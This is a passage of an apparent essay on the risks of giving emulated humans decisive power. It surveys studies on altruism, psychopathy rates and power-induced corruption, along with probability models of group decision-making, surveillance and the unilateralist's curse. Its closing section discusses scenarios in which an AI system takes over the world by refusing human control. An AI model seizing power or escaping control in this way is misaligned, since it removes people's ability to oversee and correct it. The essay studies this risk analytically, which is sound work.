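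However, the third of players who give nothing might still spare humanity. A dictator loses a dollar for every dollar given away, whereas sparing humanity might require only a hundred-billionth of a galaxy. Somebody who keeps all ten dollars might still give up a cent to save a stranger's life. The game is better evidence of how people would divide the rest of the galaxy than of whether they would spare anyone.

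Generosity is hard to predict from an easily recognised trait such as sex. In pooled data from nearly 15,000 players, women gave 4.2 percentage points more than men, and the gap was wider when the money went to a charity. Individual players differed far more, with some giving nothing and others giving half.

Nationality is not much more useful. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain roughly 90 percent of the world's population. To measure altruism, the researchers asked people how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a comparable local sum, and how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything back. The money was hypothetical, but the researchers had chosen the questions that best predicted what people did in experiments with real payments.

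Differences between countries accounted for 12.3 percent of the variation in altruism, 8.2 percent in trust and 7 percent in negative reciprocity, the willingness to take revenge or punish unfairness. Differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. On these figures, the typical gap in altruism between two people from one country is only about 6 percent smaller than the gap between two people from anywhere in the world.

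Some of the variation within countries is noise, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Falk and colleagues consider a very pessimistic case in which a person's answers on two occasions correlate at only 0.33. The share of variation that lies between countries would then be about three times as large, or 37 percent for altruism. Falk and colleagues are confident that this share does not exceed half.

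The United States, Canada and Australia together had the highest average altruism of any region, at 0.26 standard deviations above the world average. Eastern Europe had the lowest, at 0.22 below. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Eastern European would be more altruistic than a random person from the first group about 36 percent of the time. So the person who proposed emulating a modern American could have picked almost any living nationality without much changing the odds of getting an altruistic person. The survey provides no evidence about people from the past 10,000 years, whom the proposer thought more dangerous.

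Choosing clever people to emulate might help slightly, but it might also favour people who are more inclined to retaliate. People who rated themselves better at maths scored higher on altruism, by about 0.04 standard deviations for each point on an eleven-point scale, and higher on negative reciprocity by about the same amount. The questions on negative reciprocity included one about punishing people who treat others unfairly, which is public-spirited, and one about taking revenge even when it would leave the respondent worse off. Someone who gives generously to good causes and also tends to settle scores could still be a risky person to emulate and hold in a computer against their will, even if they work well with colleagues.

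Across countries, average altruism was almost unrelated to average negative reciprocity, or willingness to take revenge, so the makers of an emulation could not assume that a generous group is also a forgiving one. Willingness to take revenge declined with age and was lower among women than men.

All of this depends on the questions measuring what they are meant to. The World Values Survey, another international poll, asks people whether they resemble someone who thinks it important to do something for the good of society. Across the 35 countries that could be compared, average answers correlated with Falk and colleagues' measure of altruism at only 0.20, which could easily be chance. Both questions sound like reasonable tests of altruism, but neither would distinguish Ana from Ben, because two people can donate the same amount and want completely different futures.

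### How common dark traits are

A few people may be much more dangerous than average. Psychopathy involves a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and deceitfulness, often behind a charming manner. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics, and estimated that 4.5 percent were psychopaths. Rates in the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent.

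Much of this range comes from how researchers decide who counts as a psychopath. The usual standard is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A rater interviews the person, reads their records, and scores 20 items for a total of up to 40. A score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. A shorter version has 12 items. Most of the other studies used self-report questionnaires. The last column below gives the chance, calculated from each rate, that a team of ten picked at random from that population would include at least one psychopath.

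| Method or group | Estimated rate | 95% interval | At least one in a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, either version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% | 11% |
| Other methods | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% | 43% |
| Adults in the community | 1.9% | 0–5% | 17% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% | 57% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% | 75% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% | 25% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% | 56% |

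The high figure for organisations comes from only three samples, with 668 people in total: American managers, Australian purchasing professionals and the staff of an Australian advertising agency. The figure for students may also be too high. None of the seven student samples used the Checklist, while three of the six community samples did, so part of the difference between students and everyone else could be due to method. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed both factors together, the type of sample still mattered and the type of instrument narrowly missed statistical significance.

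The low figure also has problems. Researchers developed the Checklist in prisons, and it counts juvenile delinquency and breaking parole towards the score. Callous people who have never been in trouble with the law will therefore tend to score lower, and the makers of an emulation might easily choose such a person by mistake. One of the samples that used the Checklist also left out men with antisocial personality disorder, who would probably have raised its rate. Questionnaires avoid these problems but rely on deceitful people to describe themselves honestly. That may work in an anonymous survey, but it would hardly work for candidates who knew they would lose a kind of immortality if they scored high.

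*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions earlier warnings that 6, 12 or even 21 percent of people in some groups were psychopaths, and stresses the importance of how psychopathy is defined and measured. This is especially important because a growing body of research treats psychopathy as a matter of degree. If it is, the threshold score of 30 is partly a convention, and someone who scores 28 would still be unsafe to put in charge of the world.

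Occupation is a weak guide to psychopathic traits. In an online survey of 5,400 people, the psychologist Kevin Dutton found the most psychopathic traits among British chief executives, lawyers, broadcasters and salespeople, with surgeons, priests and civil servants also in the top ten. Nurses, therapists, teachers and accountants were among the lowest. People chose to take part, so the ranking may not be reliable. But Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues also found higher levels among managers than among other workers, and among employers than among psychologists. In the proposal to upload 1,000 engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople, most of the risk might therefore come from the businesspeople.

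Dark traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together, and people who score low on honesty in personality tests tend to score higher on all three. Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler argued in *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018) that such traits share a common core. They call it D and define it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests while ignoring, accepting or even enjoying the harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. If they are right, screening for D might catch some dangerous people who would pass a test for psychopathy alone.

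But neither a single score for the core nor the figures for psychopathy would distinguish people who ignore harm from people who enjoy it. This is a serious gap, because a ruler who enjoyed other people's suffering might keep them alive to make them suffer.

Barnett and Grilo agreed that most people would not choose human extinction, and surveys support them. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that most people thought extinction would be bad. They also asked people to compare a world at peace, a disaster that killed 80 percent of humanity and one that killed everybody. Most thought the difference between peace and the first disaster was larger than the difference between the two disasters, though fewer thought so when asked to consider the long-term consequences. An ordinary person with great power would therefore probably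 try to keep people alive, but might not care much about permanently losing what the future could have held unless somebody brought it up.

### What happens when people get power

In ordinary life it is hard to tell whether power makes people worse or whether bad people seek it. Experimenters can separate the two by giving power to randomly chosen people. Many have done this by asking participants to remember or imagine having power, a method called priming. Participants primed this way have seemed more confident, less willing to take advice and worse at seeing another person's point of view.

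In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) define power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others who cannot do the same in return. Experiments that ask people to remember having power give them neither the discretion nor the means. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly, and they lose nothing when they make a decision about imaginary money.

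Some of the findings have not held up. In a well-known experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had just written about having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment at about 20 universities for *Many Labs 3* (2016) and did not find the effect. This is a good reason to put more trust in experiments where participants could gain something real and harm a real person, though it doesn't show that power is harmless.

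*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports two such experiments with students at a Swiss business school. The first had 478 participants, 162 of them randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about pay. With one follower, the default gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 by taking 60 from the follower. Some leaders could also gain 150 by taking 180 from the follower. Other leaders had three followers. The selfish options always took more from followers than they gave the leader.

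| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the most selfish option | 39% | 61% |
| With the most selfish option | 59% | 78% |

These are the researchers' statistical model's estimates of how likely a leader was to choose either of the selfish options, with the followers sitting in the same room. Having more followers had about the same effect as having more options, and leaders with both behaved worst.

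Barnett guessed that at least one person in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's broad consent. In this experiment, more than a third of the least powerful leaders, and over three-quarters of the most powerful, left a fellow student worse off to gain a few dollars. But the victim also lost only a few dollars, and many people who would do that would never take someone's house.

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Beforehand, all participants said what a responsible leader ought to do, and the researchers told everyone the result. About 81 percent favoured the default and 16 percent the more generous option. Only 3 percent thought it right to enrich the leader at the follower's expense.

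Every leader started with one follower. After five rounds, 72 leaders received two more followers. After another five rounds, they also received an option that raised their own pay from 100 points to 250 and cut each follower's from 70 to 10. The other 96 leaders continued as before. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader made a selfish choice in all five rounds of a stage.

| Stage | Change for the leaders who gained power | Leaders who gained power | Other leaders |
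|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | None yet | 20% | 14% |
| Rounds 6–10 | Two more followers | 25% | 13% |
| Rounds 11–15 | A much more profitable selfish option | 39% | 15% |

Bendahan and colleagues also looked at the leaders who had said beforehand that the selfish choice was wrong. In the last ten rounds, 81 percent of those who had gained power made that choice at least once, but so did 53 percent of those with little power.

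People who scored higher on a personality test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but on average their behavior worsened with power about as much as anyone else's. This is probably the experiment's most discouraging result for anyone hoping to choose a safe person to emulate. An honest candidate would still be preferable to a dishonest one, but a test of honesty would not find people whom power leaves unchanged.

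### Did power change them, or only let them?

The leaders may have behaved worse because power altered their attitude to other people. Or they may have had the same attitude all along and responded to a better offer. Bendahan and colleagues set out a simple model that includes both possibilities. Suppose a leader takes an amount *x*, and *n* is the most that other people would consider acceptable. The leader's satisfaction is

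*L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0),

where *L* is what the leader starts with, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, and *c*(*p*) is the discomfort caused by each unit beyond the acceptable amount. The researchers assume that this discomfort shrinks as the leader's power, *p*, increases. The leader keeps taking as long as *l* is larger than *c*(*p*).

A fall in *c* would mean that power had changed the person. But the leaders in the second experiment misbehaved most after they received an option with a much larger prize, which could tempt someone whose conscience was as strong as before. The increase after they gained two more followers was smaller and only borderline statistically significant.

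Even that increase could have another explanation. The researchers kept the total loss to followers constant, so with three followers each one lost a third as much. In the second experiment, the selfish choice cut a lone follower's pay from 70 points to 10, but cut each of three followers' pay from 70 to 50. A leader who disliked leaving anyone with almost nothing would find it easier to choose selfishly with three followers, even if power had no effect on the mind.

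In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two components of power, again with real payments, and also measured how leaders reasoned about moral problems. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning, and those with more options took more for themselves. These results suggest that controlling many people may change how a person thinks, while having more choices mostly lets people do what they already wanted.

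If power only reveals what a person already wanted, a thorough enough test could in principle find someone who wants the right things, and a faithful emulation of that person would stay safe. But if power changes people, the copies of a sincerely kind person may still become callous, because a faithful emulation would reproduce the ordinary human process that causes the change.

Some evidence suggests that a strong conscience can reverse the effect. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, is about moral identity, meaning how important being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers traced this to moral awareness, finding that feeling powerful made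 people with a strong moral identity more likely to notice that a decision had a moral side, and made the others less likely to.

An earlier experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues similarly found that power had worse effects on people who think of relationships as exchanges than on people who think more about what others need. If these results are right, some people improve with power, and the makers of emulations should look for such candidates.

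It is not obvious how this fits with the Swiss leaders, whose honesty did not protect them. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and someone can be careful to tell the truth without caring much about fairness. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, while the Swiss leaders controlled other people's pay. Feeling powerful may bring out a person's ideals more easily than a chance to double their earnings does. The Swiss experiment seems the closer match for a question about real power, but it did not measure moral identity, so some of its leaders may have had the protection that DeCelles and colleagues describe.

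Testosterone seems to matter as well. In the second Swiss experiment, gaining power worsened the behavior of leaders with high testosterone more than twice as much as that of leaders with low testosterone. The researchers measured the hormone in saliva and did not alter it, so something else about those leaders could be responsible. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment there on 206 people. Researchers told all of them that they had earned the best score for leadership, then made half of them the "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and gave the other half an equal say. They measured narcissism with a standard questionnaire and concluded that power corrupts people by making them more narcissistic, especially if they already have high testosterone.

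If so, narcissism is partly a result of power, and a low score before scanning would be less reassuring than it sounds. A questionnaire filled in during a single session can't show whether the change would last. In an emulation, though, the level of a hormone would be a number in a program, so the makers could hold it down, which nobody can safely do to living leaders. They would first need a model that included hormones, and they would be changing the person's character as well as reducing a risk.

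Selfish choices increased more during the Swiss experiment among leaders who were younger, male, extroverted or conscientious. Hanson expects competition to favour workers who are extroverted and conscientious, but also older. Bendahan and colleagues warn that the experiment's figures combine leaders who gained power with leaders who didn't, so they don't show that conscientious people are easier to corrupt. But they are a reason not to assume that someone hard-working and reliable is also safe.

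### From a few dollars to permanent power

The Swiss leaders, who were students, earned an average of $59 in the longer experiment, and the most successful earned $98. They held power over three people for part of one session. The emulations in the thought experiment would have power over everyone for thousands of subjective years, and nobody could take it away from them.

Higher stakes might make some people behave better. In the final stage, each Swiss leader who had gained power had to give up 60 percent of the most they could earn to leave their followers with the default. An emulation with most of a galaxy would give up a far smaller share to spare Earth, so slightly selfish people might treat Earth better than they treated their followers in the experiment.

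The experiments also leave out fear. A leader in the Swiss study had no reason to fear the followers, because they could do nothing to him and did not know who he was. A freed emulation might fear being overthrown or deleted, and that fear is one of the main reasons to expect it to hold on to power and use it harshly. The experiments could not test for cruelty either, because no university could let participants do serious harm to see how many would. The students chose only between being fair and being greedy.

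The leaders who gained no power are more informative about the effects of time than those who did. They made 15 tempting decisions in a row and behaved no worse at the end than at the beginning, so repetition by itself didn't corrupt them over that span. An emulation that faced one such decision a day for 3,000 subjective years would make more than a million. We can't tell from the experiment whether a decline too slow to see over 15 rounds would show up over a million, and such a decline would be the most natural way for a decent person to go wrong.

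The leaders were anonymous to each other, but they knew that researchers would see every choice. People in dictator games give only about half as much when they believe that not even the experimenter will know what they gave, so the Swiss results may well overstate how well people behave when no one is watching. But some emulations might behave well for the sake of their place in history, since whoever ruled the world would be studied more closely than anyone else who ever lived.

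The model above also shows why good behaviour with a little power might be a poor guide to behaviour with a lot. Suppose a leader gains 5 from each unit taken but feels discomfort worth 6 for each unit beyond the acceptable amount, and so stops there. If more power reduces the discomfort to 5.5, the leader's behaviour doesn't change, but if it falls to 4.9, the leader takes everything available. Two candidates could have equally good records as head of a laboratory, even though one would switch to taking everything as a government minister and the other never would. If the one who would switch had a billion copies, most of them would do so at about the same time.

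Real people change less abruptly than this. Even in the last stage, when the selfish option was most profitable, an estimated 22 percent of the leaders who had gained power never chose a selfish option, and many others chose one only in some rounds. Such gradual change would give supervisors some warning, as long as there were still supervisors able to act on it.

An emulation would at least make the experiments better. Bendahan and colleagues observed the same leaders before and after they gained power, but could not see how any one of them would have behaved in the same rounds without it. With an emulation, a researcher could start a hundred copies from the same saved moment, give half of them power over real colleagues, and measure how much worse power made this person behave. The researcher could also raise the stakes step by step to find where behaviour began to change. But giving a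 copy power that nobody could take back would no longer be an experiment. Rulers have faced stakes closer to those than any student has, though they were not given power at random.

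## Who ends up with power and how many people must agree

How people come to power affects the risk of catastrophe because it determines who gets power and how many others have to agree before anyone can use it. Simple probability calculations show how large these effects could be.

Let *p* be the share of people who would cause a catastrophe if nobody could stop them. Nobody knows what *p* is, so most of the calculations below use 1 percent as an illustration.

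If someone emulates one randomly chosen person and makes a billion copies, the risk is just *p*, or 1 percent. The number of copies doesn't matter, because they all start with the same character and would fail together. Now suppose that 100 different people each have enough power to cause a catastrophe alone. The world is safe only if all of them are safe, so with *n* people the risk is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

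which is about 63 percent for 100 people. If a majority has to agree, a catastrophe requires at least 51 dangerous people in the group of 100. The chance of that is a binomial tail, the sum of

C(100, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>100 − *k*</sup>

for every *k* from 51 to 100, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 100. It comes to about 6 × 10<sup>−74</sup>, or zero for any practical purpose.

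| Share of dangerous people | One person, copied | Any one of 100 can act alone | 51 of 100 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | almost 0 |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The bottom row shows that voting only protects against a minority. Most of the Swiss leaders who gained power made selfish choices they had earlier called wrong. If a catastrophe came from a temptation that common, a majority vote would be more dangerous than picking one person at random.

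When dangerous people are rare, a group can remove most of the risk without requiring a majority to agree. If *p* is 1 percent, requiring two of the 100 people to agree cuts the risk from 63 percent to 26 percent. Requiring three cuts it to 8 percent, and five to 0.3 percent.

### People who fail together

These figures assume that each person's chance of being dangerous is independent of the others'. That isn't true of copies, which share the same character. Suppose the group of 100 consists of 20 copies each of five people. If any member can act alone, the risk falls from 63 percent to 5 percent, because the group contains only five different characters. But if a majority must agree, the risk rises from almost nothing to about 1 in 100,000, because three dangerous originals are enough to make up a majority.

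Different people can fail together too. They might all hear the same persuasive argument, accept the same bad edit or lose control of their computers in the same break-in. Power might also change most of them in the same way. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that something makes most of the group dangerous at once, the risk is at least 0.5 percent, however many members the group has. In a large voting group, almost all of the risk would come from shared failures like this, so finding members who differ from each other would help more than adding members.

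A dangerous minority might also refuse to accept losing the vote. It could bribe, threaten or expel other members. If one member controls the hardware that the rest run on, that member effectively decides for the whole group.

A majority can also agree to harm people who have no vote. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021) uses data from 1800 to 2020 and treats atrocities as attempts to gain territory, made worse by identities that divide people into us and them. Religion, ethnicity and ideology were all associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. Democracies overall committed fewer atrocities than autocracies, but Christian liberal democracies did not. These findings are associations, and they depend on how states across two centuries are classified. Still, they give biological humans a reason to be nervous about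 a council that only emulations elect, even if it follows its own rules.

### Well-meaning people who act alone

Well-meaning people can cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action that affects everybody. They all want what is best for everybody, and each relies on their own judgement. A harmful action will still happen if even one member overestimates its benefits by enough, and that becomes more likely as the group grows. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

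In their model, the action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate of it is *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*d*) is the chance that the error is no larger than *d*, the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is again 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, but *p* is now the chance that a good person makes a mistake. Suppose the errors in people's estimates of an action's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of judging the action to be good. With five people, the chance that the action is taken is 58 percent if any of them can act alone and 3 percent if they decide by majority vote.

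One historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. He thought a few rabbits would be good for hunting and could do little harm, but the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Some people fear that emulations would carry out a fatal physics experiment, which would be a more serious case.

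Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. Talking to each other may be enough. If it isn't, each person can ask what it would mean if no one else were in favour, since their decision makes a difference only then. In one version of the model, where actions are good or bad equally often, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value at 0.54 or more. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

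The group could also vote, or let the tallest member decide. Letting the tallest member decide prevents the most optimistic person from always getting their way, even though the tallest person's judgement is no better than anyone else's. Emulations of one person would be less subject to the unilateralist's curse because they would mostly make the same mistakes, but a vote among them would correct very few of those mistakes for the same reason.

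The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action, so requiring unanimity is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If each of 100 emulations had a 1 percent chance of vetoing an urgent safety measure, the measure would fail 63 percent of the time.

History gives some reason to doubt the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in past centuries were so deferential that the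 curse could have been a useful corrective.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects more narrowly that the curse does not affect everyone, because rational people who know about it can adjust for it. That is correct, and the higher thresholds above are one such adjustment. But everyone has to adjust, because in a population of a billion, one overconfident emulation that has never heard of the curse could cause a catastrophe.

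Ellsberg's case also differs from the physics experiment because other people could read what he leaked and decide what to do about it, while nobody could respond to an experiment that destroyed the planet. A sensible rule for emulations might let any one of them raise an alarm, as Shulman's treaty inspectors could, but require many to agree before starting anything irreversible.

### The few who would destroy everything

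In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers a world in which many more people could act alone. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it, but some would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives could include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions or curiosity.

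Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, enough to destroy every large city. If only nine people had the weapon, the chance that any of them belonged to the group would, at that rate, be about nine in a million. When only a few actors have such a weapon, Bostrom worries more about incentives for ordinary people to use it, such as the fear that a rival is about to strike first.

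Making people nicer would therefore do little once everyone has the means to kill on a massive scale. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, reducing the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 wouldn't make us safer. We don't know how few attackers it would take, because we don't know whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everybody.

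But when only a few people have the means, screening them can reduce the risk significantly. Bostrom's example is a dangerous biological technique that only certain laboratories can use at first. Vetting their staff more closely would reduce the risk for a few years. The same would apply to the first emulations. If the makers planned to copy only one person, halving *p* would halve the risk.

Whoever screens the candidates would have to look for more than callousness. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists several kinds of people who might do so if they could, including apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved, extreme environmentalists who want humanity to die out, and negative utilitarians, who aim to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this aim seems to recommend a "world-exploder".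 Somebody could reach that conclusion out of compassion and pass any test for psychopathy. But many people who accept an abstract theory would never act on its most extreme implication, so rejecting everyone who holds such views would exclude plenty of harmless candidates.

If too many people already have the means to cause a catastrophe, Bostrom thinks the general solution is to stop them before they act, which could require monitoring everyone all the time. In one scenario he describes, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer when it detects suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income. Emulations would be easier to watch, since whoever ran their computers could inspect everything they did.

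A system like this makes it much harder to act alone, but someone has to run it. If the police were all copies of one randomly chosen person, the risk of catastrophe would fall from almost certain to about *p*. That is a big improvement if the original risk really is so high, but otherwise society would have given one person's copies decisive power to prevent a much smaller risk. Bostrom says little about the downsides of surveillance, but says any overall judgement would have to count them.

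### How dangerous people get ahead

In the calculations so far, dangerous people have been no more likely than anyone else to gain power. Suppose instead that a dangerous person is *r* times as likely as a safe person to gain it. The chance that whoever ends up in power is dangerous then becomes

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

| How much likelier a dangerous person is to gain power | Chance that the person in power is dangerous |
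|---|---|
| A tenth as likely | 0.1% |
| Equally likely | 1% |
| 10 times as likely | 9% |
| 100 times as likely | 50% |

Small advantages can multiply to give an *r* of 10 or more. If dangerous people were twice as likely as safe people to win each of five promotions, *r* would be 32, and the person at the top would be dangerous 24 percent of the time.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) gives reasons to expect *r* to be greater than 1. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people often crave power and fame, and their traits may help them get it. The most dangerous are probably those who control their impulses well enough to avoid prison and psychiatrists. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

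Althaus and Baumann think it is crucial to screen the first people to be emulated. They want researchers to develop tests that a clever liar cannot fool, perhaps by measuring how someone's brain responds to another person's pain. Such tests do not yet exist, and governments could abuse them by labelling their opponents psychopaths.

An imperfect test might not make up for a bad pool of applicants. Suppose a test catches half of the dangerous candidates and wrongly rejects a tenth of the safe ones. If the candidates are a random sample with *p* at 1 percent, someone who passes has about a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous people are ten times as likely to apply, that chance rises to about 5 percent. In that case, at least as far as character is concerned, the makers would do better to emulate an untested stranger chosen at random, who has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous.

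Althaus and Baumann point out that hereditary monarchs and people who win office by lottery are as likely to be malevolent as the population at large, so they may be less malevolent than people who win power through fierce competition. But a lottery can't select for competence, and a good selection process could also do better than chance on character. The makers of an emulation could draw names at random and then test the people they drew. Those people would still have to agree to a scan, though, and anyone who wanted to rule the world would probably agree more readily.

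### What rulers have done

Althaus and Baumann base much of their case on dictators, especially Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on former comrades, gave detailed instructions for torturing people and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao also issued instructions for torture, and enjoyed watching it. Hitler had a film made of the executions of men who had tried to assassinate him, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched it repeatedly. All three built enormous personality cults. Althaus and Baumann think a ruler like this who had emulation and advanced AI might never die or lose power.

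These cases are good evidence that some people would do terrible things with great power, but they are not a random sample. Althaus and Baumann started with men responsible for some of history's worst atrocities and then described their characters. To judge how much character matters, we would also need to know how many rulers with dark traits killed few people, and how many ordinary people committed atrocities once in office. To estimate *r*, we would need to know about all the people who tried to gain power and failed.

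Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that it is hard to assess the personality of someone long dead, and that historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also acknowledge that political instability or extreme ideology may have mattered more than personality. But they argue that malevolent people are more likely to adopt such ideologies, so it may not be possible to separate the causes neatly.

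One reader thought character was getting too much credit, even as an explanation of why democracies kill fewer of their own people. Democratic leaders may have dark traits too, but they see little to gain from killing. On this view, a dangerous person in a democracy does less damage because too many others would have to agree. That protection would disappear if emulations took decisive power, however they had behaved before.

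Kim (2016) examines leaders who came to power through revolutions and points out that revolutions create instability, which could lead to mass killing, but also bring a different type of leader to power. If instability causes the killing, even a kind emulation might do badly after a chaotic takeover, whereas if the cause is the type of leader, it matters more who is able to take over.

Comparisons between dictatorships give more evidence about how many people must agree. In a personalist dictatorship, one person or a small circle holds power with little restraint from a party, an army or other institutions. Political scientists link such regimes to more violent repression, a higher risk of war and a greater chance that the state will fall apart when the regime collapses. Economists have found that it is mainly personalist dictatorships that grow more slowly than democracies, while dictatorships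 with stronger institutions grow about as fast. This fits the idea that even a few people with real influence over decisions can prevent some of the worst ones. But ruthless leaders may be more likely to remove those people, in which case personalism would partly result from the leader's character.

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, as when soldiers won't fire on a crowd. According to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, a ruler's personal control of the security forces affects both whether people protest and how those forces respond. When personalist regimes fall, democracy is less likely to follow than after other dictatorships. An emulated ruler could have even more control by staffing the security forces with its own copies, because then only one person would have to agree.

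Some of the past violence might not recur, however. Rulers can use mass killing to weaken powerful rivals by attacking the groups that support them. A ruler with no rivals would not have that motive.

Althaus and Baumann also mention autocrats who seem to have had better characters and did some good: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Mikhail Gorbachev, Kemal Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Only some of them gave up much power. Juan Carlos did so most clearly, inheriting Franco's authority in 1975 and helping turn Spain into a democracy. Gorbachev loosened the Communist Party's control of the Soviet Union, but he resigned only after the country had fallen apart. Lee stepped down as prime minister of Singapore after three decades but stayed in the cabinet for two more. Atatürk and Marcus Aurelius ruled until they died.

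We cannot estimate how often people with great power give it up from five well-known cases. Juan Carlos is an encouraging example for anyone who favours choosing leaders without open competition, because he was born into a royal family and Franco picked him, although Franco expected something quite different from him. None of the five could have ruled forever without anyone's help, so we don't know what they would have done if they could.

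### Human takeover and AI takeover

If power tends to go to the wrong people, a human ruler might not be safer than a machine. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, but he calls the paper a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions. An emulation would have a person's motives but could run for as long as a machine.

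Davidson expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a random person would. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers can reward an AI for being kind and watch it much more closely than a society watches its citizens.

But Davidson is interested in the people and AI systems that would actually seize power, so those are the ones to compare, rather than a random person and a random AI. Those who would seize power are probably worse than average. As an invented example, suppose we score how good everyone's values are. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those scoring below −2 take over. About 2 percent of people and 16 percent of AI systems would do so. The people who took over would average −2.4 and the AI systems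 −3.6. So AI systems could be better than people on average and still make worse rulers, because their values vary more.

Davidson then argues that this picture is too simple, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for laws, property and other people's freedom than on what they want for the distant future. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that the AI's developers had failed to make it accept human control, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values. He also doubts that an AI would want something completely alien, since he thinks humans and AI systems tend to form similar concepts.

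Davidson thinks a person who took over the world would probably be self-obsessed and might be sadistic or vengeful, and that an AI would be less likely to have these traits. He acknowledges that many unpleasant people behave badly to get ahead and might behave better once they had nothing left to gain. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be better than a person at avoiding disastrous mistakes, although a sensible ruler could take an AI's advice.

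The fact that someone took power is stronger evidence about them in some cases than in others. Few people would lead a coup, so someone who does is probably unusual. In the thought experiment about a billion copies, the proposer gave a random American a 90 percent chance of seizing control. If nearly everyone in that position would seize control, doing so is weak evidence about any one of them. Assuming that a catastrophe requires a seizure, the proposer's figures of 90 and 15 percent imply an *r* of only about 1.1. The copies of a random American could therefore be much safer rulers than a person who schemed for decades to get the same power.

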